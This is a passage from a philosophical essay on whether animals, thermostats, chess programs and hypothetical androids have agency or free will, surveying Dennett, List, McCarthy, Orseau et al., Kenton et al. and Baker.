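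The spider's detour is good evidence of planning, but it does not show that the spider could have done something else in exactly the same conditions. A deterministic system could take the same route, and could take a different one if the rocks were elsewhere. Adding randomness would not be enough either, just as it would not make a thermostat free. Steward's view requires the animal itself to make the difference, and the hardest part to explain is what that adds to mechanism and chance.

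In *Free Agents* (2023), the geneticist Kevin Mitchell argues that agency evolved, beginning with single cells that acted to keep themselves going and growing as nervous systems allowed animals to learn, compare options and plan further ahead. He thinks physics leaves some of what happens next undetermined, so the way an organism is organised can help to settle it. Potter takes a similar position in a doctoral thesis that Mitchell supervised, *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025). Potter argues that behaviour depends mainly on what things mean to the organism, not on the exact chemistry that carries the meaning at a given moment. Potter also argues that more than one action can be physically possible for a deliberating agent, and that the agent can have enough control over which one it takes that the outcome is not luck.

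Like Mitchell, Potter treats agency as a matter of degree. Someone who steals bread to feed a starving family has less control over the situation than someone who steals it for fun, though both exercise some agency. Potter does not count everything that living things do as agency, and rejects the claim that embryos literally control their own development on purpose.

One can accept that agency evolved by degrees without accepting that it needs an open future. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, argue that determinism would not undermine agency, because agency depends on control from within. For them, an agent's degree of agency depends on how many layers of control it contains and how deeply they are nested. A bacterium could then have a little agency and a person a great deal, even if each has only one possible future.

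## A chess computer explained with and without goals

Self-maintenance and nested layers of control are facts about how a system is organised. Dennett proposed a criterion based on how well we can predict a system by treating it as an agent, regardless of its organisation. His main example, a chess-playing computer, is awkward for anyone who wants to use the criterion to decide what has free will, because people readily say that a chess program wants to protect its queen, but few think it is free.

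### Three ways to predict a chess program

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies, called stances, that a player can use to predict a chess computer's next move.

From the physical stance, you would predict the computer's move by applying the laws of nature to its exact physical state and tracing the electricity through its circuits. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. People mostly use the physical stance to predict breakdowns, such as the computer not replying because nobody has plugged it in.

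From the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume that each part does its job. If you had the program, you could follow its instructions by hand and arrive at the same move. The parts can be transistors and switches, or whole routines that propose strategies and test their consequences. Your prediction fails if the machine breaks down.

From the intentional stance, you also assume that the design is good. You work out the best move, given the goal of checkmate, the rules of chess and the computer's information about the position, and predict that the computer will play it. The prediction can fail even if nothing breaks, because the program may have a weakness. The intentional stance also may not narrow the choice to one move. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimates that it usually rules out only 90% of the legal moves, which would leave three in a position that allows thirty.

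The same person can, without contradiction, use the physical stance to repair the computer, the design stance to improve the program and the intentional stance to play against it. When their predictions conflict, the physical stance is the most accurate and the intentional stance the least, but the extra accuracy usually takes far more work than anyone can do.

By 1971, according to Dennett, even the designers of the best chess programs could no longer predict them from the design stance. An opponent's best hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human. Dennett thought it misguided to ask whether the computer really had beliefs, since the prediction is the same whether we say it has "beliefs" or "information".

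Ten years later, Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim in *True Believers* that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if we can predict its behaviour "reliably and voluminously" from the intentional stance, and that being a believer consists in nothing more. The predictions must be voluminous because the stance occasionally works for almost anything. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. This was useful for protecting a water pump, but it predicts little else about lightning. With people, the stance works almost all the time and on almost every subject.

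### List's redescription

List applies a similar test to free will, and a chess program at first seems to pass it. The program rates the result of each legal move with a formula called an objective function and plays the move with the highest rating. If three moves rate 0.2, 0.5 and −1, it "chooses" the second. Economists and political scientists describe human choices in the same way, with a set of options, a goal and a selection.

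List then describes the same program without any goals. Its possible states are the positions on the board, and a rule assigns each position exactly one next position, the one called best in the first description. This description includes no options or choices. Since it seems to explain the program's behaviour equally well, List concludes that we need not see the program as choosing. He takes the same view of the thermostat, because we can describe its mechanism without mentioning beliefs or desires. List would attribute free will only where explaining behaviour in terms of choice is clearly better, as he thinks it often is for people.

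In a footnote, List concedes that if we have to refer to the objective function to state the chess computer's rule, we may not have got rid of the choice. We could avoid mentioning the function by listing the next position for every possible position, but chess has far too many positions for that. In practice, the rule would be "go to the position with the highest rating", which is the first description without the word "choose". The thermostat doesn't have this problem, because "start the furnace at 19°C and stop it at 21°C" is a complete rule that mentions no goal. List's argument is therefore stronger for thermostats than for chess computers. He could answer that calculating a rating is only arithmetic, and that calling it a goal is our interpretation. He would then have to explain why the same isn't true of whatever process in the brain ranks a person's options.

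List also disagrees with Dennett about what a successful explanation shows. In *True Believers*, being predictable from the intentional stance is what makes something a believer. For List, a good intentional explanation is only evidence that the system has certain real capacities. His driving licence, similarly, is evidence that he can drive, but his ability does not consist in having a licence. Theories that include gravity explain the movements of objects very well, which is evidence that gravity exists, but gravity would exist even if nobody had a theory of it.

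This distinction makes List's conclusion about the chess computer more cautious than it first appears. If we can explain the program without goals, we lack one kind of evidence that it has free will, but this does not show that it lacks free will. List says that attributing free will to the program would be an over-interpretation, because it would credit the program with richer capacities than it plausibly has. This argument rests on simplicity and plausibility, so new evidence about the program could outweigh it.

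### Comparing agent models with device models

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between the two kinds of explanation into a calculation. A device model describes a system as a rule that connects inputs to outputs, while an agent model describes it as pursuing a goal, perhaps with some mistakes. The observer starts with a collection of each kind of model, gives the two collections equal prior probabilities, and works out how probable each makes the system's observed behaviour. If the agent models give that behaviour an average probability of *A* and the device models an average of *D*, the probability that the system is an agent is *A* / (*A* + *D*).

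Suppose we watch an unknown program make three chess moves. Our one device model reacts only to the last piece the opponent moved, and it gives each move a probability of 0.2. We also have two agent models, which we consider equally likely. A program trying to win would make each move with probability 0.5, and a program trying to lose would make each with probability 0.1.

- *D* = 0.2³ = 0.008
- *A* = ½ × 0.5³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 0.063
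- Probability of an agent = 0.063 / (0.063 + 0.008) ≈ 0.89

The program is probably an agent, and if so, it is almost certainly trying to win. Three more moves that fit equally well would raise the probability that it is an agent to 0.99. Allowing for too many goals lowers this probability. If we had started with fifty equally likely goals, and the other forty-nine fitted as badly as trying to lose, it would be only 0.30 after three moves.

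Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device models reacted to the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it. Their agent models headed for one of the balloons, with some allowance for error. The results were as follows:

| What the triangle did | Better model | How many times more probable it made the behaviour |
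|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | Nearly 100,000 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent models explained this much better than the device models if they allowed the goal to change, and much worse if they did not. When the triangle followed the walls, the device models did better. An onlooker might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid the walls, but that was not one of the four goals in the agent models. Which kind of model explains the movement better therefore depends on which goals the observer thinks of in advance.

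Orseau and colleagues also discuss Dennett's examples informally. They consider the thermostat a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. They judge AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, differently. Its policy network plays well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. By this reasoning, a strong game-playing program is a good candidate for an agent, which conflicts with List's treatment of the chess computer.

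The short description "It wants to win at Go" has an advantage because its length does not include the work of finding good moves, which the observer must do to predict a move. Orseau and colleagues point out that if computing time is not counted, a device model can contain a general procedure for finding the best action for any goal. The device description then never needs to be longer than the agent description by more than the length of that procedure. List's rule for the chess program uses the same method. To keep the two kinds of description distinct, the observer can also count the time that each model takes to compute, but then the answer may depend on how much computation the observer can do.

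### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, as if it were trying to stop the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

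Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this should start going left. If it does, the cheese is part of the reason for its choice. If it still goes right, it may just have a habit of turning right.

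We can test a thermostat in the same way by altering the heater so that it cools the room. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat turns the heater on and leaves it on, even as the room gets colder. It does not adapt, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. But if its designers had known what the heater would do, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently. The thermostat and its design process therefore adapt as a combined system, which does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

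They apply the same reasoning to programs that learn from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished program usually is not, because it no longer learns. A bacterium, which counts as an agent by the criterion of self-maintenance, might fail this test for a similar reason. If its food became poisonous, the cell would probably keep swimming towards it, although natural selection might change its descendants.

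A chess program could pass or fail, depending on how it works. If the rules changed so that the checkmated player won, a program with a fixed objective function would keep checkmating its opponents and losing. A program that read the rules from a file and worked out their consequences would start trying to get checkmated once someone edited the file. People also need to be told when the rules change, but they can then adapt without being redesigned. Whether the program passes therefore depends on whether editing the file counts as informing it or redesigning it.

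A commenter on *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, an online discussion of the intentional stance, argues that the stance may predict a system well in every situation we have observed, but that this does not explain why it works or show that it will work in very different situations. The commenter accepts Dennett's account of how people think about agents, but wants other evidence, such as details of the mechanism, before relying on the stance to forecast what an AI system will do.

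### Agency and frames of reference

Both formal tests require the observer to make some choices first, such as which goals to consider or which variables to measure. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every test of agency requires such choices. Their four conditions, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues, are that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to what it senses. They call the choices needed to apply these conditions a reference frame.

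The problem is easiest to see when we try to draw a boundary between an agent and its surroundings. When someone uses a stick, we can treat the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The source of an action also depends on how we divide up a system. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning program in which one part, the actor, selects actions and another, the critic, predicts the reward they will bring. A detailed diagram represents these parts as two agents with different goals, while a coarser one represents the whole program as a single agent.

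Goals are even easier to invent. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always gives a setting of 20°C has the goal of giving that setting, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Any behaviour is consistent with valuing every outcome equally. To exclude such cases, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help explain something. Whether a working thermostat adapts also depends on what kind of change we require, since it responds differently to different temperatures but always follows the same rule.

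Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, since a passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train but moving relative to the platform. But physicists can define those frames exactly and convert a speed from one to the other. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically or settled how to choose a suitable one. Some choices may turn out to be much better than others. Barandiaran and colleagues could also reply that a bacterium builds its own membrane, so its boundary does not depend on the observer in the way that the status of a stick does.

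### Does free will depend on the observer's ignorance?

*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* describes an objection in which a Martian scientist can predict everything a person does from physics alone. We say that a lectern has no beliefs because we can predict its behavior at least as well from the physical stance as from the intentional stance. But for the Martian, the same is true of people. It seems to follow that people have beliefs relative to us but not relative to the Martian.

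List's account of free will faces the same objection. He allows that if an AI system were so complex that non-intentional explanations became practically infeasible, we could say the same about it as we do about people. Suppose a company loses the code of its chess program, and nobody can work out how the program plays until an engineer finds the code again. It would be absurd to say that the program had free will only while the code was missing. The objection also revives the argument that people differ from thermostats only in complexity, because people would count as free only as long as they were too complex for a non-intentional explanation.

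Part of the answer is that the intentional explanation has to succeed; it is not enough for other explanations to fail. Being complicated therefore cannot by itself make something an agent. Nobody can predict next month's weather in detail from physics, but assuming that storms have beliefs does not help. Similarly, the triangle that moved at random was hard to predict with either kind of model, and it was still classified as a device.

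In *Real Patterns*, Dennett gives a more general answer. He imagines sending someone a picture made of 900 black or white dots, which takes 900 bits to describe dot by dot. If the picture is regular stripes with nine dots wrong, it is quicker to send the rule for the stripes and a list of the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, so the list takes 90 bits. If the dots are random, no description is shorter than 900 bits. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if there is a more efficient description than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The random picture therefore has no pattern, but the stripes are real even if nobody notices them.

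He then applies this idea to a chess computer in a world whose physics is completely known. That world is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each either on or off. At each step, a square with exactly two neighbours that are on stays as it is, a square with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other square is off. Applying this rule predicts the whole grid perfectly. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough grid can contain a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program. By one estimate, a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take up about 10 trillion squares. If each square were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about 3 kilometres across.

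Everyone here knows the physics, but someone who recognises the chess program can predict its next move by thinking about chess, without calculating trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of steps. Dennett makes a similar argument in *The intentional stance*, where Martians predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians have missed a real pattern if they don't see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

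This is a good reply to the objection that beliefs exist only relative to ignorant observers, but it makes the chess computer harder to dismiss. If the pattern in the computer's moves is real even for someone who knows all the physics, the pattern doesn't disappear because List can also describe the program without goals. The thermostat is still a doubtful case, since describing its goal is hardly shorter than describing its switch.

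Dennett leaves some of the interpretation to the observer. Two people might interpret Ella's behaviour differently and both predict it well overall, yet disagree about some important decisions. Each could treat their own failed predictions as the occasional errors that any simplified description produces. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which interpretation is right. MacBride (2023), in *Choice Paralysis*, uses this kind of indeterminacy to challenge List. It raises a problem for causal control, for example, because if nothing settles which of two intentions Ella had, nothing settles which of them made the difference to her action.

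List answers the objection about ignorance by distinguishing an indicator from what it indicates. When the engineer finds the code, we learn something about the program, but its capacities do not change. Whether an intention makes a difference to an action also does not depend on the observer, because List's two counterfactuals are true or false regardless of what anyone can calculate. In the Nautilus interview, he reportedly argues that sceptics look for the causes of actions in the basic laws of physics, where the concept of a cause does not exist. On that view, a Martian who thought only about particles could predict the stockbroker's order without knowing what caused it. A critic might ask whether a cause that appears only at certain levels of description still depends on someone's choice of level.

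In the abstract of a 2024 draft, List's test was whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as an agent that makes choices. In the 2025 version, the test is whether we have good explanatory reasons to do so. The new wording is less vulnerable to the objection. The Martian may not need the intentional stance, even if we do, but it could still have a good reason to use it if the stance captures a pattern that physics alone would miss.

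In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues that a good reason to explain an animal's behaviour by its goals is that the goal unites behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common. He thinks Dennett sometimes relies on a weaker reason, which is that we don't know the animal's chemistry. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so we have no reason to mention goals, even if we know nothing about the creature's chemistry.

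Bennett accepts that complexity matters, but he means a particular kind of complexity in behaviour, not the number of parts. He adds that this has nothing to do with whether the system is an animal or an artefact. A strong chess program seems to have this kind of complexity. It may sacrifice its queen in one game and slowly advance a pawn in another, and these moves have little in common except that each helps it to win.

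The program could therefore reasonably be called an agent in a narrow sense, but List's account of free will would still require alternative possibilities, and some philosophers would require more. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, accepts his three conditions as necessary but not sufficient. It distinguishes functional autonomy from strong free will, which requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of one's values. A chess program can sacrifice its queen to win, but it cannot decide that something else matters more than winning. According to the critique, the ability to revise ultimate goals requires consciousness and emotions such as resentment and gratitude.

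## A deterministic program that works out what it can do

A chess program usually has many legal moves, but if the program is deterministic, its complete state determines which one it will play. To meet List's second condition, alternative possibilities, the program must have been able to play a different move. John McCarthy thought a deterministic machine can have real choices. He wanted to explain the phrase "I can, but I won't," which his daughter Sarah said when she was four.

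### What "can" means

In *Free Will: Even for Robots*, McCarthy (2000) treats the world as a set of connected parts that send signals to one another. To find out what one part can do, we replace its outputs with other signals and leave everything else as it is. The part can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals would bring it about. We ignore whatever inside the part determines the signals it actually sends.

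His example has three parts, each of which holds a number that starts at 0. At every step, part 2 adds to its number the signal from part 1 and twice the signal from part 3. At the first step, part 1 sends a 2 and part 3 sends a 0, so part 2 goes from 0 to 2. Its number never falls, so it will never be 1. If part 1 had sent a 1 instead, part 2 would have gone to 1, so part 1 can put part 2 in state 1, but won't. Part 3 can't, because part 1's signal takes part 2 to at least 2 whatever part 3 sends. All three parts are deterministic, but there is still a clear difference between not doing something and being unable to do it.

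What a person can do depends on which part of them we imagine replacing. If we replace the movements of their joints, they can jump over a building, because some sequence of movements would achieve it. If we replace the nerve signals to their muscles, they can't make the jump because their muscles are too weak, but anyone can ride a unicycle, since the right signals would keep it upright. If we replace only their decisions, they can't dial the president's private telephone number unless they know it. McCarthy thinks each of these senses of "can" is useful and none is the single correct one.

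A thermostat also has alternatives in this sense. If we disconnect it from the furnace and send the signals ourselves, we can make the room warm or leave it cold. What a part can do depends on its place in the system and not on how it works inside, so this definition alone does not distinguish a thermostat from a person.

### Comparing the results of actions

McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, adds that the system must work out its options for itself. Let Result(*a*, *s*) be the situation that would follow if the agent took action *a* in situation *s*. An agent with two possible actions then follows this rule:

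- If it prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), it does *a*₁.
- Otherwise, it does *a*₂.

The first stage computes the results of both actions and leaves open which one the agent will take, so it describes a branching future. The second stage picks a branch. In McCarthy's example, "greedy John" will have $2 million if he takes one action and $1 million if he takes the other. John prefers more money, so he takes the first. Anyone who knows this about John can predict his choice, but he still makes it by comparing two futures.

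The thermostat fails because it has no first stage. At 19°C it starts the furnace without working out what would happen if it left the furnace off. A small change would let it do this. If the room gains 4°C an hour with the furnace on and loses 2°C an hour with it off, an improved thermostat could predict that in half an hour the room would be at 21°C with the furnace on or 18°C with it off. It would then start the furnace, because 21 is closer to the target of 20. This device would heat the room in much the same way as the old one, but it would have free will on McCarthy's account.

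Many people will think this shows that the account requires too little. That would not trouble McCarthy, who disagrees with Dennett's view that free will requires a complex system. He is willing to call what he describes "imitation free will" if someone's philosophy rules out real free will. He leaves praise and blame to a more elaborate theory.

McCarthy's account concerns how a system reaches its decisions, so two systems can behave identically and differ in free will. For example, one noughts and crosses program might compare the results of its moves, while another looks up each position in a table. They could play the same games, but only the first would have free will by this account. A table for the whole of chess would be impossibly large, so McCarthy conjectured that any successful chess program must compare alternatives. AlphaGo's policy network casts some doubt on this conjecture,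 because it plays Go well without searching through future moves.

McCarthy thinks that almost no animals compare the results of their possible actions, though he would like someone to check. He proposes an experiment in which an ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off a shelf. The prize then bounces off six baffles and lands in front of either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, which gives 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. If the ape learned from 32 of them and then succeeded with the other 32 without further trial and error, it would probably be predicting the bounces. People often don't compare results either. For example, they blink to protect their eyes from a twig without choosing to. Someone who weighs a short cut through the bushes against the risk to their eyes is exercising free will. With practice, this kind of deliberate behaviour often becomes more like a reflex.

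### Knowing that one has choices

McCarthy distinguishes having choices from knowing that one has them. A typical chess program scores its moves one at a time and plays the best one. It doesn't consider the set of moves as a whole, which human players do when they notice that a position is "cramped", meaning it offers few moves that aren't disastrous. They may then try to cramp their opponent.

An agent that knows about its choices can also try to get more of them. For example, someone might drive to work instead of cycling so that they can shop on the way home if they feel like it. People sometimes prefer fewer choices, as when they make a promise, but McCarthy admits that he cannot yet state formally when this happens.

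This knowledge also helps an agent learn from its mistakes. *The deterministic robot determines that it needs to become nondeterministic* (Kort, 1988) quotes a message in which McCarthy asks whether a deterministic robot could do better in future by reasoning that it could have done something different. On McCarthy's definition of "can", the robot can reason this way without being wrong about physics. It works out what a different output would have led to in the same surroundings, and changes how it decides next time. When it looks ahead, it has not yet computed what it will do, so it makes sense to consider everything its outputs could achieve.

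### One detailed future, several at the level of agency

In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) requires alternatives that are open to agents as they are, not just ones that would be open if something about the agents had been different. Suppose an obsession makes someone psychologically unable even to try to do anything else. It may still be true that they would succeed if they tried, but List argues that this does not give them the ability to do otherwise.

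He looks for alternatives in the relation between two levels of description. Imagine a tiny world with four detailed states, which we group into three larger ones:

| Detailed state | Larger state | Next detailed state | Next larger state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deciding | 3 | Drinking tea |
| 2 | Deciding | 4 | Drinking coffee |
| 3 | Drinking tea | 3 | Drinking tea |
| 4 | Drinking coffee | 4 | Drinking coffee |

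Every detailed state has exactly one successor, so the world is deterministic at that level. But the larger-scale state "Deciding" can lead to tea or coffee. The larger-scale state depends entirely on the detailed one, and the laws at the detailed level still hold. List concludes that determinism in physics does not imply determinism in psychology, and he calls the actions that remain open at the larger scale "agentially possible".

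His definition compares whole histories at the larger scale, not just present states. This excludes some trivial kinds of openness. For example, whether a thermostat's furnace is on at 20°C is not open, because the room's earlier temperature determines it.

We could group states in many ways, and List chooses the grouping that the best theories of human behaviour use. These theories describe people as having several options, and they allow for weakness of will, in which someone acts against their preferences. List accepts that if psychologists found a fully deterministic theory at this level, people would not have free will in his sense.

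A chess program that always plays its highest-rated move meets McCarthy's condition, which requires only that it compare alternatives. It seems to fail List's, because if we describe it by its ratings and its rule for using them, only one move can follow, and so it has no alternatives. If a programmer made it choose at random between its two best moves, more than one move could follow from the same ratings, but it is hard to believe that this would make the program freer. List could answer that decision theory counts every legal move as an option, even if only one is rational. But then the alternatives come from the theory's list of options, and the grouping of states shows only that physics does not rule them out.

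### Coins, weather and missing information

The table would work equally well for a coin if we replaced "Deciding" with "In the air", and tea and coffee with heads and tails. Today's weather map is likewise consistent with both rain and sunshine in ten days. Mapping Ignorance's *Why emergent levels will not save free will (& 2)* (2019) makes the related point that a rose does not flower freely, even if its flowering is a real higher-level process that nobody can reduce to physics.

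List accepts that his model can also produce chance at a higher level. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, he responds by distinguishing two kinds of openness. A theory of coins assigns probabilities to outcomes, whereas a theory of human action describes options and an agent who selects one, often for a reason. A coin also fails his other two conditions, because it has no intentions that could control how it lands. These differences are enough to deny free will to coins, but they mean that branching does little to distinguish people from other things. To show that a robot has choices, we would first have to show that it is an agent.

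The other objection is that the options only seem open because we lack information. If we know only that the world is in the state "Deciding", we might give coffee a probability of one half, but that falls to zero once we learn that the world is in detailed state 1. Knowles (2025) writes in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* that "freedom is not contingent on ignorance", and reports that Elzein and Pernu press this point against List. In *Supervenient freedom and the free will deadlock*, Elzein and Pernu (2017) conclude that views like List's do not end the stalemate between compatibilists and incompatibilists. Gebharter (2019) goes further in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, using a probabilistic model built on List's assumptions to argue that physical determinism makes it impossible to do otherwise at the level of agency.

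List replies that the objection brings in facts from the wrong level. Openness at the level of agency means that the agent's history, described at that level, does not settle what comes next. Someone who knew every psychological fact would still find both drinks possible, so the openness does not come from missing psychological information. He also questions whether physics must have a lowest level that overrides the others. With Marcus Pivato, he showed that a world could consistently have an endless series of levels, deterministic at the even-numbered ones and indeterministic at the odd-numbered ones. Such a world would be neither deterministic nor indeterministic overall.

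The endless series is hypothetical and would not help if our world has a lowest level. The first reply is better because it shows that the openness does not depend on what any particular observer knows. But a critic can grant this and still ask why freedom should depend on the psychological level alone. Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, argue that List's position, which he calls "compatibilist libertarianism", is consistent only as a form of ordinary compatibilism. They think dropping the libertarian part would help him answer recent objections.

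### Whether a program could have castled

Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett, in *Who's Afraid of Determinism?* (2002), imagine two chess programs that play each other repeatedly on a deterministic computer. The programs avoid playing the same game every time by using pseudo-random numbers, which look random but come from a fixed rule.

A simple rule of this kind is to multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and take the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 8, this gives 43, which leaves a remainder of 11. Suppose one program rates castling and a knight move equally, and castles only if the next number is even. It gets 11, moves the knight and loses. Whenever we restart the computer in exactly the same state, it will move the knight again.

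Taylor and Dennett think that to find out whether the program could have castled, we should look at situations very similar to the actual one rather than an exact replay. If the last number had been 7 instead of 8, the rule would have given 38, which leaves 6, and the program would have castled. A program whose designer forgot to include castling would not have castled whatever the number was. So the first program could have castled but the second could not. A programmer who wants to improve them needs to know this difference, which an exact replay would never reveal.

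List calls this a "broad" method, which allows some "wiggle room" around what actually happened. He has drawn on their work, but thinks the method may seem somewhat ad hoc because it needs a principle for deciding which differences to allow. His own principle keeps the facts about agency fixed and lets the physical details vary.

### The incompatibilist's answer

An incompatibilist can agree that the program could have castled in all of these senses and still say that none of them is the sense in dispute. The senses differ in what they keep fixed:

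| Sense of "could have" | What stays fixed | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | Everything outside the agent | The agent's outputs |
| Taylor and Dennett | The general situation and the agent's design | Small details |
| List | The history at the level of agency | The physical details behind it |
| Incompatibilist | The whole past and the laws of nature | Nothing before the choice |

The best-known argument for using the last sense is the consequence argument. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together imply everything a person does now. Nobody can change the past or the laws, so nobody can do anything other than what they imply. Some compatibilists respond by denying that the past or the laws are fixed in the relevant sense, but *No easy compatibilism* notes that many philosophers find this too much to accept.

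List answers by citing the linguist Angelika Kratzer's observation that "can" always means "can, in view of certain facts". We can get from London to Paris by plane, train or bus in view of the available transport, but we may only be able to take the bus in view of our bank balance. When a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, the relevant facts are the murderer's capacities as an agent, not the position of every particle. This fits how people talk, but an incompatibilist can say that judges leave out the particles only because they know nothing about them.

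Knowles offers a reason that does not depend on ignorance. "Anyone would have done the same in those circumstances" is a good excuse if the circumstances are external, such as a threat. If they include the person's own desires and values, it only means "anyone exactly like me would have done the same", which is no excuse. Knowles therefore proposes keeping the external circumstances fixed and letting the person's psychological traits vary. This is close to McCarthy's definition, and it gives a moral reason for separating the agent from its surroundings, as McCarthy does.

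Knowles also denies that keeping more facts fixed makes the incompatibilist's sense of "possible" more real than the others. If we kept every fact fixed, including future ones, only what actually happens would be possible, and the word would be useless. But Knowles accepts that the incompatibilist's sense is the default until compatibilists justify another. The point about excuses is a good justification when we are deciding whether to blame someone, but it is less persuasive to a person who is deciding what to do and wants to know whether the future is already settled.

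### Quantum agents

If determinism is the obstacle, quantum physics may seem to offer a way round it, since on some interpretations it leaves certain events to chance. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue that a purely quantum system could not even be an agent. They require three things of an agent:

1. It can build a model of the world.
2. It can use the model to evaluate the likely results of different actions.
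3. It can reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility (the expected value of its results, as in the cleaning robot's choice between two rooms).

Someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus, for example, has to imagine both and weigh the exercise against the risk of rain. Thermostats and simple robot vacuums, which only react to what they sense, don't meet these conditions, though some AI textbooks call them agents.

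A quantum agent has to copy information from its surroundings to build the model, and then copy the model to try out each action. But the no-cloning theorem shows that no process can copy every unknown quantum state. Suppose a device turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. A quantum system can also be in a combination of the two, written 0 + 1 (leaving out the numerical factors). Quantum processes act separately on each part of a combination, so the device turns 0 + 1 into 00 + 11. Two independent copies would be (0 + 1)(0 + 1) = 00 + 01 + 10 + 11, which is a different state.

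The agent could take a state out of its surroundings instead of copying it, but then the state would no longer be there to act on. Adlam and colleagues argue that the third condition would fail even if the agent had unlimited perfect copies. Because quantum processes treat each part of a combination separately, no such process can compare the simulated results and reliably carry out the best action. Approximate copies are not accurate or general enough to solve the problem.

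"Purely quantum" excludes decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings makes a system behave more classically, with stable states that other things can copy. Brains and ordinary computers have plenty of such states, so the argument leaves room for quantum events inside an agent. But anyone who bases free will on those events has to explain what they add to the classical parts that do the modelling and comparing. Adlam and colleagues take no side on determinism, and they allow an agent to choose with some randomness as long as the choice is not entirely random.

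### Unpredictability

List rejects the view, held by some writers, that a free agent must be unpredictable. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant. They can predict this because they know his reasons, which doesn't show that he had no choice. Unpredictability doesn't show that an agent has a choice, either. An opponent can predict whether a chess program will castle only by knowing the rule that generates its pseudo-random numbers, but the program works the same way whether or not the opponent knows the rule.

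McCarthy also thinks free will does not depend on whether a system is random, quantum mechanical or chaotic (so sensitive to small changes that nobody can predict it for long). He points out that East Germany denied its citizens choices, not the kind of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics or chaos theory.

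## An android whose desires were chosen by its maker

A deterministic program can compare the results of its possible actions and take the one it prefers, but someone else decided what it prefers. People who doubt that robots have intentions often say that a robot only does what its programmers told it to. A hypothetical android can test this objection. It looks and talks like a person, and it plans its days around a desire its maker chose for it, to look after an elderly man called Tom. The objection could mean that the android has no intentions, or that its intentions really belong to its maker.

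### Baker's argument from the first person

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argues that machines have no intentions:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have a first-person perspective, which no description of it from outside can replace.
3. Machines lack a first-person perspective.
4. Therefore machines are not agents.

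Baker relies on Hector-Neri Castañeda's account of intention for the second premise. On this account, to intend something is to think and endorse a thought such as "I shall do A", though not necessarily in words. A story shows why the "I" matters. Kidnappers hit J. Johnson, a New York multimillionaire, on the head and leave him by a road in Vermont. He forgets who he is and ends up on a sheep farm. When he reads about the missing J. Johnson in the newspaper, he believes that J. Johnson is rich, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the Vermont lottery, and the newspaper reports that J. Johnson has lost everything. Now he believes that he is rich and that J. Johnson is not. Both beliefs are about the same man, so thinking of oneself as "I" is different from thinking of oneself by name. The difference affects what people do, since he would stay where he was even if he decided that J. Johnson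 ought to go home to New York.

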